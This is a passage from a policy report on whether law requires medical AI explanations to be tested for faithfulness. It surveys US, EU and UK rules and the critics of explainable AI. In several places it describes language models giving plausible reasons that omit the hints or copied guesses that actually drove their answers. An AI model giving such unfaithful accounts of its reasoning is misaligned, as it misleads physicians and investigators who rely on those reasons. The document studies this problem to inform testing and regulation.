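| Accredited laboratory | Repeat of the main tests on cases the developer has never seen | The exact product, with enough queries for thousands of runs |
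| Regulator | Checks of protocols and results, and investigation of failures | Registered plans, raw results, and the power to order a new test on a stored version |

The access a laboratory needs depends on the test. For a cue test, it only has to edit records and read the assistant's replies, so it can test a closed model. Some removal tests use the model's probabilities, which a supplier may not release. A test that randomises the model's weights requires access to them, so the developer would have to run it or give the laboratory a copy of the weights.

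Independent testing matters because developers' results can be too optimistic. *SMART* (Lohachab, Jung and colleagues, 2026) cites a sepsis model from the software company Epic that scored 0.63 in an independent evaluation, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own reports, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. These scores measure accuracy rather than the quality of explanations, and differences between the patients tested may account for some of the gap. Still, someone other than the developer should also test a model's explanations.

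Lohachab and colleagues designed a standard record for medical models that lists the developer's claims separately from validated results and links each version to the one that replaces it. It also stores a digital fingerprint of each document, so that nobody can alter the document unnoticed. The fingerprint can't show that a result was correct, so someone still has to repeat the test. A laboratory that depends on developers for business may hesitate to fail them. A regulator could reduce that pressure by assigning the laboratory and requiring it to publish every result.

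## What medical regulation now asks of explanations

A company can choose to test the emergency assistant's explanations, but a hospital will also want to know what the law already requires. It needs to know whether the product must give an explanation, whether anyone must test the quality of any explanation it gives, and whether that test must cover this model in this use or can rely on results from another model or clinic.

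Whether a provision on explanations binds a company depends on the legal status of the document it appears in. Statutes and regulations are binding. Guidance sets out how a regulator interprets the law, and a company can usually depart from it if it meets the law in another way. Proposals and consultations are not binding, even when the government has welcomed them.

### The American exemption for software that clinicians can check

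American law doesn't require medical software to explain itself. It does give companies a reason to offer explanations, because software that lets clinicians check its advice can escape regulation as a medical device. Congress created this exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The software must meet four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as the trace from a heart monitor.
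2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to health professionals.
4. Its purpose includes letting them "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

Those criteria are binding law, but the FDA interprets them in non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), whose current version dates from 29 January. For software to meet the fourth criterion, the agency recommends that the company state who should use it and for which patients, and list the information it needs. The company should also describe in plain language how it developed and validated the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical studies. The output should give relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or unexpected data.

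Most of this information describes the software in general, so a hospital could read it once, before buying. A physician can learn why the software made a recommendation for a particular patient only from the output. The FDA writes that seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient helps clinicians, for example by showing how the patient's details match a guideline's criteria.

One of the FDA's hypothetical products suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, having learned from 100,000 cases at 10 clinical sites. The decision isn't urgent, and clinicians have the time and training to review it, but the product still fails the fourth criterion. The maker doesn't adequately disclose what information the software takes from the patient's record. It also gives too little detail about its data for clinicians to judge whether the results apply to their own patients. Finally, clinicians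 can't find out which key variables influenced the recommendations. The FDA considers these faults together, so the example doesn't show whether the third alone would have been enough to fail the product.

The maker could fix the last fault by having the software list its key variables. Read literally, the FDA's wording calls for the variables that actually influenced the recommendation, so an unfaithful list wouldn't be good enough. But in its guidance the FDA doesn't ask the maker to test the list. It asks for study results on the algorithm and its recommendations. It adds that developers may need usability testing "in some cases" to find out whether they have met the criterion. Such a test could show that clinicians understand the list, but not that the listed variables influenced the recommendation.

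Citations have a similar weakness. In another example, software ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies. It fails because clinicians can't see the full study reports and the software doesn't identify the studies that best match the patient. A maker could correct both faults and still mislead people. When Chanda and colleagues tested a dermatology assistant, physicians usually switched from a right answer to a wrong one if they thought the assistant's citations supported the wrong answer.

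The recommendation about missing data is easier to test, since anyone can remove a result from a record and see whether the output mentions that it is missing. In Kamalov's dementia study, the Qwen models acknowledged missing tests only about half the time unless the prompt listed them. The FDA doesn't say how reliably software must acknowledge missing data.

### How the exemption depends on the clinic

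The emergency assistant would almost certainly count as a device, however good its reasons. The FDA doesn't consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis of its advice. Its examples of devices include software that uses heart-tracing reports and blood results to identify patients who may be having a heart attack, which is about as urgent as a suspected clot in the lung.

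The same assistant could avoid device regulation in a memory clinic. The FDA describes software that recommends a treatment plan for patients with cognitive impairment, using their diagnosis, other illnesses, age, sex and preferences. The software gives only one recommendation, which would normally count against it. But the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria. The FDA would take the same approach to software that suggests possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results. If the treatment-planning software also analysed PET scans, it would be a device.

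A hospital that moved the assistant from its emergency department to its memory clinic might therefore remove it from FDA oversight. Old evidence about explanations is also least reliable after such a move, so the hospital would have to request a new test itself.

The FDA is concerned about automation bias in urgent decisions, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. The agency is probably right that time pressure makes this worse. But the physicians in the dermatology experiment were answering study questions and still followed bad advice. Having time to check a recommendation does little to protect against error if the reasons given for it are convincing but wrong.

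The exemption therefore relies heavily on explanations without requiring evidence that they are faithful. A company that might face FDA review for hiding its software's reasoning may avoid review if the software instead shows plausible but unfaithful reasons. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can bring exempt software back under regulation if it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, but only after notice and a comment period, and someone has to discover the problem first.

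### American rules for software that is a device

If the assistant is a medical device, its maker must confirm that the finished product works for its intended use. The evidence must therefore be about that product, which comes much closer to testing each model in each domain. But the rules don't require separate evidence about explanations. An FDA reviewer who thought the assistant's reasons could mislead physicians might ask for such evidence, while another might be satisfied that its diagnoses are accurate.

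The usual route to market also lets a company rely partly on evidence from a device already on sale, by showing that its product is "substantially equivalent" and supplying new data where differences between the two raise questions. This makes sense for a catheter made of a slightly different plastic. But a comparison based on intended use and accuracy could miss important differences in explanations, since language models with similar accuracy can differ widely in how often they disclose that they used a hint.

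The FDA published draft guidance in January 2025 on what makers of AI devices should submit and how they should manage a device over its lifetime. The draft includes an example of a model card, a short summary of a model's purpose, data and performance. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency has made finishing this guidance a top priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. The guidance is still a draft, and even the final version won't be binding. The testing framework by the four FDA researchers has even less official standing.

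The FDA also plans to draft guidance on generative AI, which writes text or creates images. In August 2026, it issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, asking for comments on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, describes the proposed approach as "competency-based". The discussion paper is a consultation and creates no duties.

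A competency approach could help or harm the case for testing explanations, depending on which competencies the FDA chooses. If the FDA includes giving accurate reasons, companies will need a way to test for it. But if the only competency is reaching the right diagnosis, an assistant could pass even if the reasons it gave had nothing to do with its answer.

The comparison with doctors also encourages broad conclusions about a model's explanations. A licensed doctor can work in many departments, partly because years of training and supervision have shown how their skills carry over. Nobody has comparable evidence for a language model's explanations. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, one model's explanations were helpful on most datasets but badly misleading on moral dilemmas. A competency in explaining diagnoses should therefore be defined for a specific kind of patient and setting.

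Some legal experts also question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that American and British officials are still working on frameworks better suited to generative AI.

### The end of the 31 source attributes

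Under a different federal programme, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to avoid lower payments from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. Since January 2025, developers of certified software that supplies predictive tools, such as a sepsis alert, have had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each tool.

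These attributes work like a food label. They include how a clinician should use the tool, its known risks and how its developer updates it, as Healthcare Dive reported when ONC adopted the rule. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, also lists the training data, validation results across demographic groups and the funding source.

None of the 31 attributes measures an explanation. A sepsis alert could meet the rule without explaining any of its alarms. The attributes are more useful for deciding whether a test result applies locally, because they cover where the developer validated the tool outside its original data. For example, a hospital could see that a tool's only outside test was in intensive care and ask for another before using the tool on ordinary wards.

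A second duty, closer to explanation quality, requires developers to analyse the risks of each predictive tool they supply under eight headings. One is intelligibility, or how well people can understand the tool. ONC set no test or pass mark for intelligibility, so a developer could comply without measuring faithfulness. A hospital could still ask what the analysis had found.

Both duties are about to end. ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, appeared in the *Federal Register* on 28 October. According to Pennic, it removes the source attributes, the risk management requirements and the duty to keep both up to date. Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026 and a few parts on 1 January, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

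ONC justifies the rule as a way to reduce the burden on developers, give hospitals more choice and support innovation. The estimated saving of $1.55 billion is for the whole rule, which removes 14 certification criteria and revises seven others, so it doesn't show whether the attributes cost more than they were worth.

HTI-5 does not remove any requirement to test explanations, because the old rule never had one. The bigger loss is the requirement to disclose background information. A hospital with a good faithfulness score for a tool still needs to know which version was scored and what kind of patients the developer used. It can require this information in its purchase contract, although a small hospital may have little bargaining power. If the tool relies on the exemption from device regulation, FDA guidance still recommends disclosing much of the same information, but that is weaker than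 a certification requirement.

### European device law and the AI Act

Under the European Union's binding Medical Device Regulation, software that a company intends for diagnosing individual patients is a device whether or not a physician can check the reasons for its advice. The memory clinic version that might be exempt from FDA regulation would therefore still be regulated in the EU.

Software that informs diagnosis or treatment normally needs assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices before sale. If a wrong decision could cause death, the software falls into the highest risk class. The maker must provide clinical evidence for the intended purpose and control the risks of use, including those from a confusing display. A notified body therefore has good grounds to ask whether the assistant's reasons mislead physicians. But the regulation doesn't require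 the assistant to give reasons, and it specifies no test for them.

The EU's AI Act is more explicit. It treats AI medical devices as high-risk if they need a notified body's assessment. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". Deployers are organisations that use the system, such as hospitals. The maker's instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". A maker could therefore argue that clear instructions and a confidence score are enough, and that it doesn't have to explain individual outputs.

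Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee the assistant be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly and overrule it. The article mentions "interpretation tools and methods" as one aid to correct interpretation. An unfaithful explanation would make correct interpretation harder. If the assistant cites low oxygen when it actually copied a colleague's guess, a physician who believes the explanation has misinterpreted the output. The article therefore gives a regulator a reason to care about faithfulness, though it doesn't use the term or set a measure of it.

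Article 9, on risk management, requires makers to test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds that they set beforehand and that suit the intended purpose. If the company relies on the assistant's reasons to help physicians catch errors, it would be sensible to read Article 9 as requiring a test of those reasons for this system in this use, with a pass mark fixed in advance. This is only a reading, though, and a company could reply that its thresholds for diagnostic accuracy are enough.

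The act also requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, unless the maker planned the change and had it assessed at the start. A company that replaced the language model inside the assistant could therefore need a new assessment of the whole system. Whether anyone re-examined the explanations would still depend on how the company and the notified body interpreted Article 9.

None of these AI Act duties applies to medical devices yet. The 2026 amendments postponed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. An assistant already on the market by then will have to comply only if its design later changes significantly.

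The duties may also change before they apply. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a revision of the device rules that would move medical devices into a different part of the AI Act, where most high-risk requirements don't apply directly. The EU would then add such requirements through device law. A company planning its tests for 2028 therefore can't be sure that Articles 13 and 14 will apply to it in their present form.

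### Technical standards and the transparency guidelines

Neither the device regulation nor the AI Act specifies how to measure whether a physician can interpret an output. Technical standards could provide a method. A company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has formally accepted, is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one on logging, transparency and human oversight for the AI Act. If it includes a method for testing explanations, that method could matter more in practice than the wording of Article 13.

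The international specification ISO/IEC TS 6254 describes aims and methods for explaining AI systems. A company could use it to choose an explanation method, but it doesn't set a pass mark for a particular medical product.

IEC 62366-1, the established standard for medical device usability, is more practical. Makers identify tasks in which a mistake could cause harm, then watch representative users do them in realistic conditions. For the assistant, one such task could be rejecting a wrong diagnosis that comes with a convincing reason. Testing this would tell a company something useful about its own product and users, but the company would still need a full reader study and a separate test of faithfulness.

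The European Commission's transparency guidelines of July 2026 cover Article 50 of the AI Act, which is mainly about telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and marking AI-generated content. A chatbot could comply with Article 50 by disclosing that it is a chatbot, without giving any reasons for what it tells a patient.

### What a European patient can demand

Makers owe the duties above to the organisations that use their products. Article 86 of the AI Act also gives a right to individuals when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. If the decision seriously affects someone, that person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

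The right in Article 86 covers only systems with uses on a particular list. Emergency patient triage is on the list, but a product isn't included just because it is a medical device. The assistant probably wouldn't be covered if it only suggested diagnoses to physicians, but a version that decided how urgently patients should be seen could be.

Even then, the hospital would have to explain only its decision and the part AI played in it, not the model itself. It might tell a patient that the assistant had recommended a low priority and that a nurse had agreed after checking the patient's pulse and oxygen. That account could be honest without revealing why the assistant made its recommendation.

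European data protection law may go further. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, and that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

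The words "actually applied" come close to requiring that an explanation be faithful. A plausible account of how such assessments usually work would not satisfy the ruling if the system had worked differently for the decision in question. The explanation must also describe the system that made the decision, not an earlier version. In these two respects, the ruling requires more of an explanation than any of the medical rules do.

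The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. Someone with access to the system can check such a statement, which is called a counterfactual. Suppose a hospital tells a patient that the software would have admitted her if her oxygen level had been below 92%. An investigator can change the figure in her record, rerun the same version of the software and see whether the result changes. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person can see.

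The ruling has limited reach in medicine because the right mainly concerns decisions made solely by automated means, and a physician who uses the assistant normally makes the final decision. However, in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a score can itself count as an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it. A patient might make the same argument about the assistant's diagnosis if physicians almost always accept its diagnoses. Neither case concerned medicine, so it is uncertain how a court would respond.

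The right also applies only after a decision, when someone asks for an explanation. It doesn't require a company to test explanations before deployment or to find out how often they are wrong. A hospital that receives its first such request after a year of use may find it has no reliable way to answer.

### The United Kingdom

Britain still governs medical devices under regulations from 2002, which it based on older European rules. These binding regulations require a device to be safe and perform as its maker intends. They don't require software to explain its outputs, and they contain no test for explanations. Some software falls into the lowest risk class, where makers certify their own products.

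The NHS safety standards also require the organisation that deploys a product to assess it, so evidence about local use clearly fits in the paperwork. The standards don't require evidence about an AI model's reasoning, and Gigiu's proposal is meant to fill that gap.

When an organisation makes a significant decision about someone without meaningful human involvement, UK data protection law gives that person safeguards, including information about the decision and a way to contest it. British courts may take the European Court's ruling in C-203/22 into account but don't have to follow it. As in the rest of Europe, a physician's involvement will often keep the assistant outside these rules.

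The official guidance is less demanding. In 2024, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the FDA and Health Canada published transparency principles for devices that use machine learning. They include telling users about a device's logic when that information is available. A company without a reliable account of its model's logic can therefore follow the principles by explaining the model's purpose, performance and limits, which may be better for patients than an invented account.

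The framework as a whole is due to change. In September 2025, the MHRA launched a National Commission to advise on regulating AI in healthcare, and the Commission published its recommendations a year later. Its central conclusion was that regulation should become "more proportionate, lifecycle-based and system-wide". The government has accepted the recommendations, according to the MHRA's *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026), but companies must still follow the existing regulations until new rules take effect.

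A lifecycle approach would suit explanations because an update can change the basis for a model's outputs without affecting its accuracy. A system-wide approach could also settle whether the developer, the hospital or an outside laboratory should repeat a test. But the central conclusion is too general to establish whether explanations are required or what evidence they need. The MHRA expects the recommendations to give health professionals better information and evidence about AI tools, but this could include a faithfulness result or be limited to an accuracy score.

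In the foreword to MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), the Commission's chairs, a hospital doctor and a general practitioner, write that any technology "has to prove its worth", with evidence of its benefits, safety and consequences. Under that principle, a company that tells the NHS that the reasons its assistant gives help physicians catch errors would need evidence for that claim.

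### The three answers compared

In the table, "whole product" means that the law requires evidence about this product in its intended use but doesn't single out its explanations.

| Rule or document | Status in December 2026 | Must an explanation exist? | Must its quality be tested? | Must the test concern this model in this use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | | | |
| Decision-support exemption | Binding law | Only to qualify for the exemption | No | No |
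| FDA decision-support guidance | Guidance | Recommended for the exemption | Usability testing in some cases | No faithfulness test |
| Device law | Binding law | No | Not separately | Whole product |
| FDA lifecycle guidance | Draft guidance | Not binding | Not binding | Not binding |
| Competency approach | Consultation | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| 31 source attributes and risk analysis | Binding for certified software until 28 December 2026 | No | No, but developers must analyse intelligibility risks | Each tool, without a test of its explanations |
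| **European Union** | | | | |
| Medical Device Regulation | Binding law | No | Not separately | Whole product |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Law, applying to medical devices from 2 August 2028 | Output must be interpretable; explanation tools only where applicable | Not explicitly, though Article 9 could cover it | Whole product |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Law, for listed uses such as emergency triage | Yes, on request | No | Explanation must concern the individual decision |
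| Data protection law after C-203/22 | Binding law, mainly for fully automated decisions | Yes, on request | No | Explanation must describe the procedure actually applied |
| **United Kingdom** | | | | |
| Medical device regulations | Binding law | No | No | Whole product |
| NHS safety standards | Binding in the NHS | No | No | Whole product, with a local assessment |
| National Commission's central conclusion | Accepted by the government, not yet law | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |

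## The case for checking outputs instead of explanations

Medical device law mostly requires evidence that a product works, not that its explanations are good. Several prominent critics of explainable AI think this is the right priority. In their view, the hospital should measure how often the emergency assistant's diagnoses are right and whether physicians do better with it, but it needn't spend money checking whether the reasons shown on the screen are the ones that produced the diagnoses.

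### Treatments that nobody can explain

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors already depend on things they can't explain. Physicians prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and researchers still can't say why lithium stabilises mood, according to *Black-box assisted medical decisions* (2023). Doctors use both drugs because good evidence shows that they help. *"Just" accuracy?* (2022) reports that London called opaque decisions "commonplace in medicine" and concluded that accuracy matters most when doctors use AI. Diagnosis can be just as opaque. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) cites estimates that up to two-thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms.

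A convincing theory can also do harm. For decades, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the chest muscles beneath it, because they believed that taking more tissue would stop the cancer from returning. Doctors found out that the theory was wrong only when clinical trials compared outcomes and showed that patients survived just as long after less drastic surgery.

The comparison with drugs supports testing each version of an AI product in each use, because a company may replace the language model inside an assistant every few months, while a lithium tablet made today contains the same drug that researchers tested decades ago. The comparison also fails when the assistant gives reasons. Doctors who prescribe lithium know that nobody understands how it works, but a physician who reads an assistant's three reasons for diagnosing a clot may believe they are how it reached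 the diagnosis.

### Explanations for a single patient

People have hoped that explanations would make clinicians trust AI, show how it reaches decisions and reduce bias. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argued that current methods were unlikely to achieve these goals for decisions about individual patients. They recommended thorough validation instead, though they didn't reject explanations for every purpose. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit AI systems and catch their flaws. An engineer can find a pattern across thousands of explanations even if some are wrong, but a physician with one patient can't tell whether the explanation for that patient is wrong.

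Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) explained in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* why such errors are hard to avoid. Typically, a developer trains a second, simpler model to imitate the first one's outputs, then presents the simpler model's workings as the explanation. The imitation can't be perfect, or the developer could just use the simpler model. If the two models give the same answer for 95% of patients, the explanation for the other 5% supports an answer that the real model didn't give. Even when the answers match, the models may have reached them in different ways. Babic and colleagues say this gives users "ersatz understanding".

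They also doubt that explanations make it easier to find out who is responsible for a mistake. In the emergency assistant, the search tool chooses which notes to retrieve and the language model interprets them, so an investigator would need to get a reliable explanation of each and combine the two. Requiring explanations could also reduce accuracy, because developers might avoid complex models that are hard to imitate.

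Babic and colleagues instead want regulators to ask how well a device performs when its intended users use it, with well-designed clinical trials for at least some higher-risk devices. They also suggest letting users change the input to see how the output changes. A physician could delete the long flight from the record and check whether the assistant still suggests a clot. This is a removal test on a single patient, so even their alternative includes a way to check the assistant's reasons.

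Their argument about imitation doesn't directly apply to a language model that writes its own reasons, although the models that leave the hints they follow out of their explanations raise a similar worry. They mainly oppose a rule that every medical AI must explain itself, and the proposal to test explanations includes no such rule. As they say, nobody can guarantee in advance that an explanation will be good for a particular patient, but the same is true of a diagnosis, and hospitals still find it useful to know how often diagnoses are wrong.

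### The open-box fallacy

*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) developed this position into a rule for deployment. They accept that evidence about a model's inner workings is valuable, but in their view it is a fallacy to make it the decisive condition for using the model. A hospital lets a surgeon operate without a theory of the surgeon's brain, relying instead on exams, supervised practice, records of results, legal liability and the power to withdraw permission.

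Proponents of checking outputs would approve each deployment, meaning a particular use by a named organisation, rather than a model in general, because a model's ability can vary sharply between similar tasks. They cite an experiment in which AI helped management consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve one complex problem correctly.

A deployment must meet six conditions. Each scores 1 if it is present and well enough documented, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a hospital wants to use the assistant for adults with chest pain:

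| Condition | What the hospital has | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Domain scope | Logs showing that nearly all queries concern adults with chest pain | 1 |
| Independent checks | An outside laboratory's comparison with confirmed diagnoses | 1 |
| Monitoring | No plan for detecting a decline after release | 0 |
| Accountability | A named safety officer | 1 |
| Contestability | A way for patients to get reasons and appeal | 1 |
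| Revocation | A rule to switch the assistant off if it misses too many clots | 1 |

Under the minimum rule the lowest score decides, so the deployment scores 0 and the hospital can't use the assistant, even though the average is 5/6, or 0.83. An average would be unsafe because the hospital has a rule for switching the assistant off, but without monitoring, nobody would know when to apply it. Once the hospital adds a monitoring plan, the minimum rises to 1. That only allows the responsible authority to consider the deployment, and the authority can still refuse.

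The rule's strictness depends on what counts as "well enough documented". A hospital with a poor monitoring plan could score 1 if the assessor only checked that a plan existed. Konrad and colleagues also rated the existing rules in five sectors as high, medium or low on each condition. Every sector has at least one low rating, which in medicine is for monitoring. If a low rating counted as a 0, the existing rules wouldn't be enough in any of the five sectors, and each company would have to fill the gap itself.

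### The two figures behind the argument

Konrad and colleagues cite a 53-point gap as evidence that understanding a model doesn't mean being able to correct it. The figure comes from *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which tested Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, on 400 patient cases. Of these, 144 contained a hazard, such as a severe allergic reaction, and the model's answers flagged 65 of them (45.1%). A probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise hazardous cases from the model's internal activity, scored 98.2%, 53 points higher.

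The 53-point gap comes from subtracting two different measures. The 45.1% is the share of hazards that the model flagged, while the 98.2% is the chance that the probe ranks a random hazardous case above a random harmless one. By plain accuracy, the probe was right in 96% of cases and the model in 70%, a gap of 26 points. The scoring also undercounted the hazards that the model flagged, because the researchers searched its answers for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed equivalents such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better search found that the model had flagged 72.9% of the hazards, which cuts the original gap to 25 points.

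The probe may also have had an easy task. Half of the cases were written by a physician for the study, and the other half were real patient messages. Two-thirds of the physician's cases were hazardous, compared with 6% of the real messages, so a probe that could only tell the two sources apart would have been right 80% of the time. The actual probe also scored about 96% on the model's first layer, where the model has done little processing, so it may have relied largely on the wording of the cases.

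The 53-point gap doesn't measure correction, which Basu and colleagues tested separately by altering the internal activity of two models in several ways. The most successful method made Qwen detect 19 of the 79 hazards it had missed, but also made it miss 4 of the 65 it had correctly detected. This result supports Konrad and colleagues better than the gap does, though it comes from small models on one task. Basu and colleagues draw a different lesson. They think regulators should require evidence that interpretability tools help people detect and correct errors, which would mean testing explanations rather than ignoring them.

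The second figure, on monitoring, comes from *Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices*, in which Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues (2024) read the FDA's public documents on 692 AI devices from 1995 to 2023. They found a prospective study for surveillance after release reported for 62 devices, or 9.0%. Konrad and colleagues first report this correctly, but later write that 9% of devices have a surveillance "plan". A company can monitor its device without mentioning it in the document. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) warns that such summaries may leave out data that companies submitted and safety work they did later. So the 9.0% shows how little the public can find out about monitoring, not how many companies do it.

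### When outcomes are late, missing or too general

Validating a device's performance can protect patients only if someone does it. The FDA has authorised 1,357 AI devices, but researchers found that only three had been tested for whether they improved patients' health, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* (2026). Reports after release don't fill the gap. Babic and Cohen, two of the critics from 2021, helped to examine the FDA's adverse event database in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), and much of the information was missing, vague or misleading.

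A supporter of checking outputs could reasonably reply that companies should therefore run more trials before they spend money on explanations. If a company can afford only one test, it should test accuracy, because a hospital has little use for well-explained diagnoses that are usually wrong.

But some outcomes arrive too late. If a company updates a three-year prediction model such as Kamalov's every six months, it will have released six more versions before it can fully check the first one's predictions. It could test each version on past patients whose outcomes it knows, but treatments and records may have changed since then.

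Other outcomes never become known. If the assistant misses a clot and the physician sends the patient home without a scan, the hospital may learn of the mistake only if the patient comes back. Treatment can also make a correct prediction look wrong, as when a model warns that a patient will deteriorate and doctors prevent it. A cue test doesn't need outcomes, though it can't show whether a copied guess was right.

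A physician also can't tell from an average when to override the assistant. If the assistant is right 90% of the time, about 10 of the next 100 diagnoses will be wrong, and the physician needs to know which ones. A confidence score can help, and the hospital can check it against outcomes. Suppose the score is 98% for 60 of the diagnoses and 78% for the other 40, and both figures prove accurate. About nine of the ten errors will then be among the 40. Basu and colleagues similarly suggest using a probe to flag likely errors for human review.

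Neither method shows the physician what to recheck, but a faithful explanation could. A physician who knew that the diagnosis depended on a low oxygen reading, and saw that the sensor had slipped off the patient's finger, would know to measure again. Clinicians in experiments have rarely used explanations this well, so the example is a better argument for improving explanations than for trusting the present ones. Explanations can also help engineers because, as Orgad and colleagues point out, ordinary tests detect failures without showing what caused them.

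Accuracy is least likely to be enough when a hospital has to ration care. A patient who is refused dialysis because there are too few machines can reasonably ask what rule the hospital applied. *"Just" accuracy?* accepts much of London's case but argues that fairness in such decisions requires explainability. Babic and colleagues also make an exception for these decisions, and would accept a less accurate model if people could see how it worked.

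### Rudin's answer

Cynthia Rudin agrees that explanations added to a black box are unreliable, but for high-stakes decisions she would replace the black box with an interpretable model. Emergency physicians already use a simple one, the Wells score, for suspected clots in the lung. It gives 1.5 points for a pulse above 100, 1.5 for an earlier clot, 3 if the physician thinks a clot is at least as likely as any other diagnosis, and points for a few other findings. A total above 4 means a clot is likely.

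Under the Wells score for pulmonary embolism, a patient with a fast pulse and an earlier clot gets 3 points, and the physician's own suspicion of a clot would raise the total to 6. Anyone reading the score can see how much the suspicion added. An AI assistant, by contrast, might copy a colleague's guess and cite only the pulse. The score's calculation is its explanation, so it can't misreport how the score reached its result, but it doesn't explain why the physician suspected a clot.

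Babic and colleagues accept that this approach works when a model uses a modest number of meaningful facts about each patient and a complex model isn't much more accurate. They think it could reduce accuracy too much for images and genetic sequences, where a single pixel or letter means little by itself. *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) favours interpretable design and discusses a neural network that reads mammograms by comparing them with earlier cases, much as a radiologist might. This is a promising compromise, but a radiologist who can see the matching case may still not know why the network rated the two as similar.

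Language models are harder still. Basu and colleagues also tested Steerling-8B, which its maker designed to be interpretable by passing information through 33,732 named concepts that people can inspect and adjust. When the researchers switched off concepts related to hazards, the model caught 17 of the 85 hazards it had missed in the physician-written cases. When they switched off random concepts, it caught 26. Both changes also made the model miss more than half of the hazards it had originally caught. Nearly all the concepts were almost inactive, so the model seems to have done most of its computation outside them. This is only one small model, but the result supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about unchecked claims of interpretability.

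### When a product gives reasons anyway

Critics and supporters of testing explanations agree that a company should test its product for each use, but they disagree about whether the test should cover the explanations. *To explain or not to explain?* (2022) argues that if well-validated explanations that users could easily understand were available, there would be no valid argument against including them in a product. Only a test can show whether a particular product has such explanations.

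The critics' advice is less helpful when a product already displays reasons. Babic and colleagues tell health professionals to be wary of such reasons, but in experiments physicians have often followed wrong advice that seemed well supported. Konrad and colleagues' contestability condition requires that people be able to obtain reasons, but they propose to measure it by the organisation's response times and the outcomes of appeals, so a hospital could meet that standard by promptly giving untrue reasons.

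The reasons on the assistant's screen are part of its output. A physician may change a diagnosis because of them, so anyone who wants to check outputs should check the reasons too. A critic could answer that if a trial shows physicians make better decisions with the reasons, it doesn't matter whether the reasons are faithful. For diagnosis this is defensible, provided that the company repeats the trial for new versions and reports separately what physicians did when the assistant was wrong. A trial isn't enough when people use the reasons to find out what the model did, as an investigator would after a missed clot.

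## How a requirement could be worded

Medical rules mostly leave the quality of explanations to the companies that sell the AI, so a regulator who wanted explanations tested would need to word a new requirement. It could require as little as a line on the label or as much as a proven explanation for every output.

### Five possible rules

The lightest rule would require only disclosure:

> If a medical AI system shows explanations, its maker must state whether anyone has tested their faithfulness and, if so, on which model version, in which context of use and with what result.

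The rule would require the emergency assistant's maker to disclose that the assistant's good score came from testing an earlier model on exam questions. But the maker could also write "not tested" in the manual, which a physician on a night shift won't read, and leave the product unchanged. The maker would spend almost nothing, and the hospital would have to run its own test, buy another product or accept the risk.

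A stronger rule would make testing a condition of showing explanations at all:

> A maker may not supply a medical AI system that shows explanations until it has tested their faithfulness for that model version and context of use and published the results.

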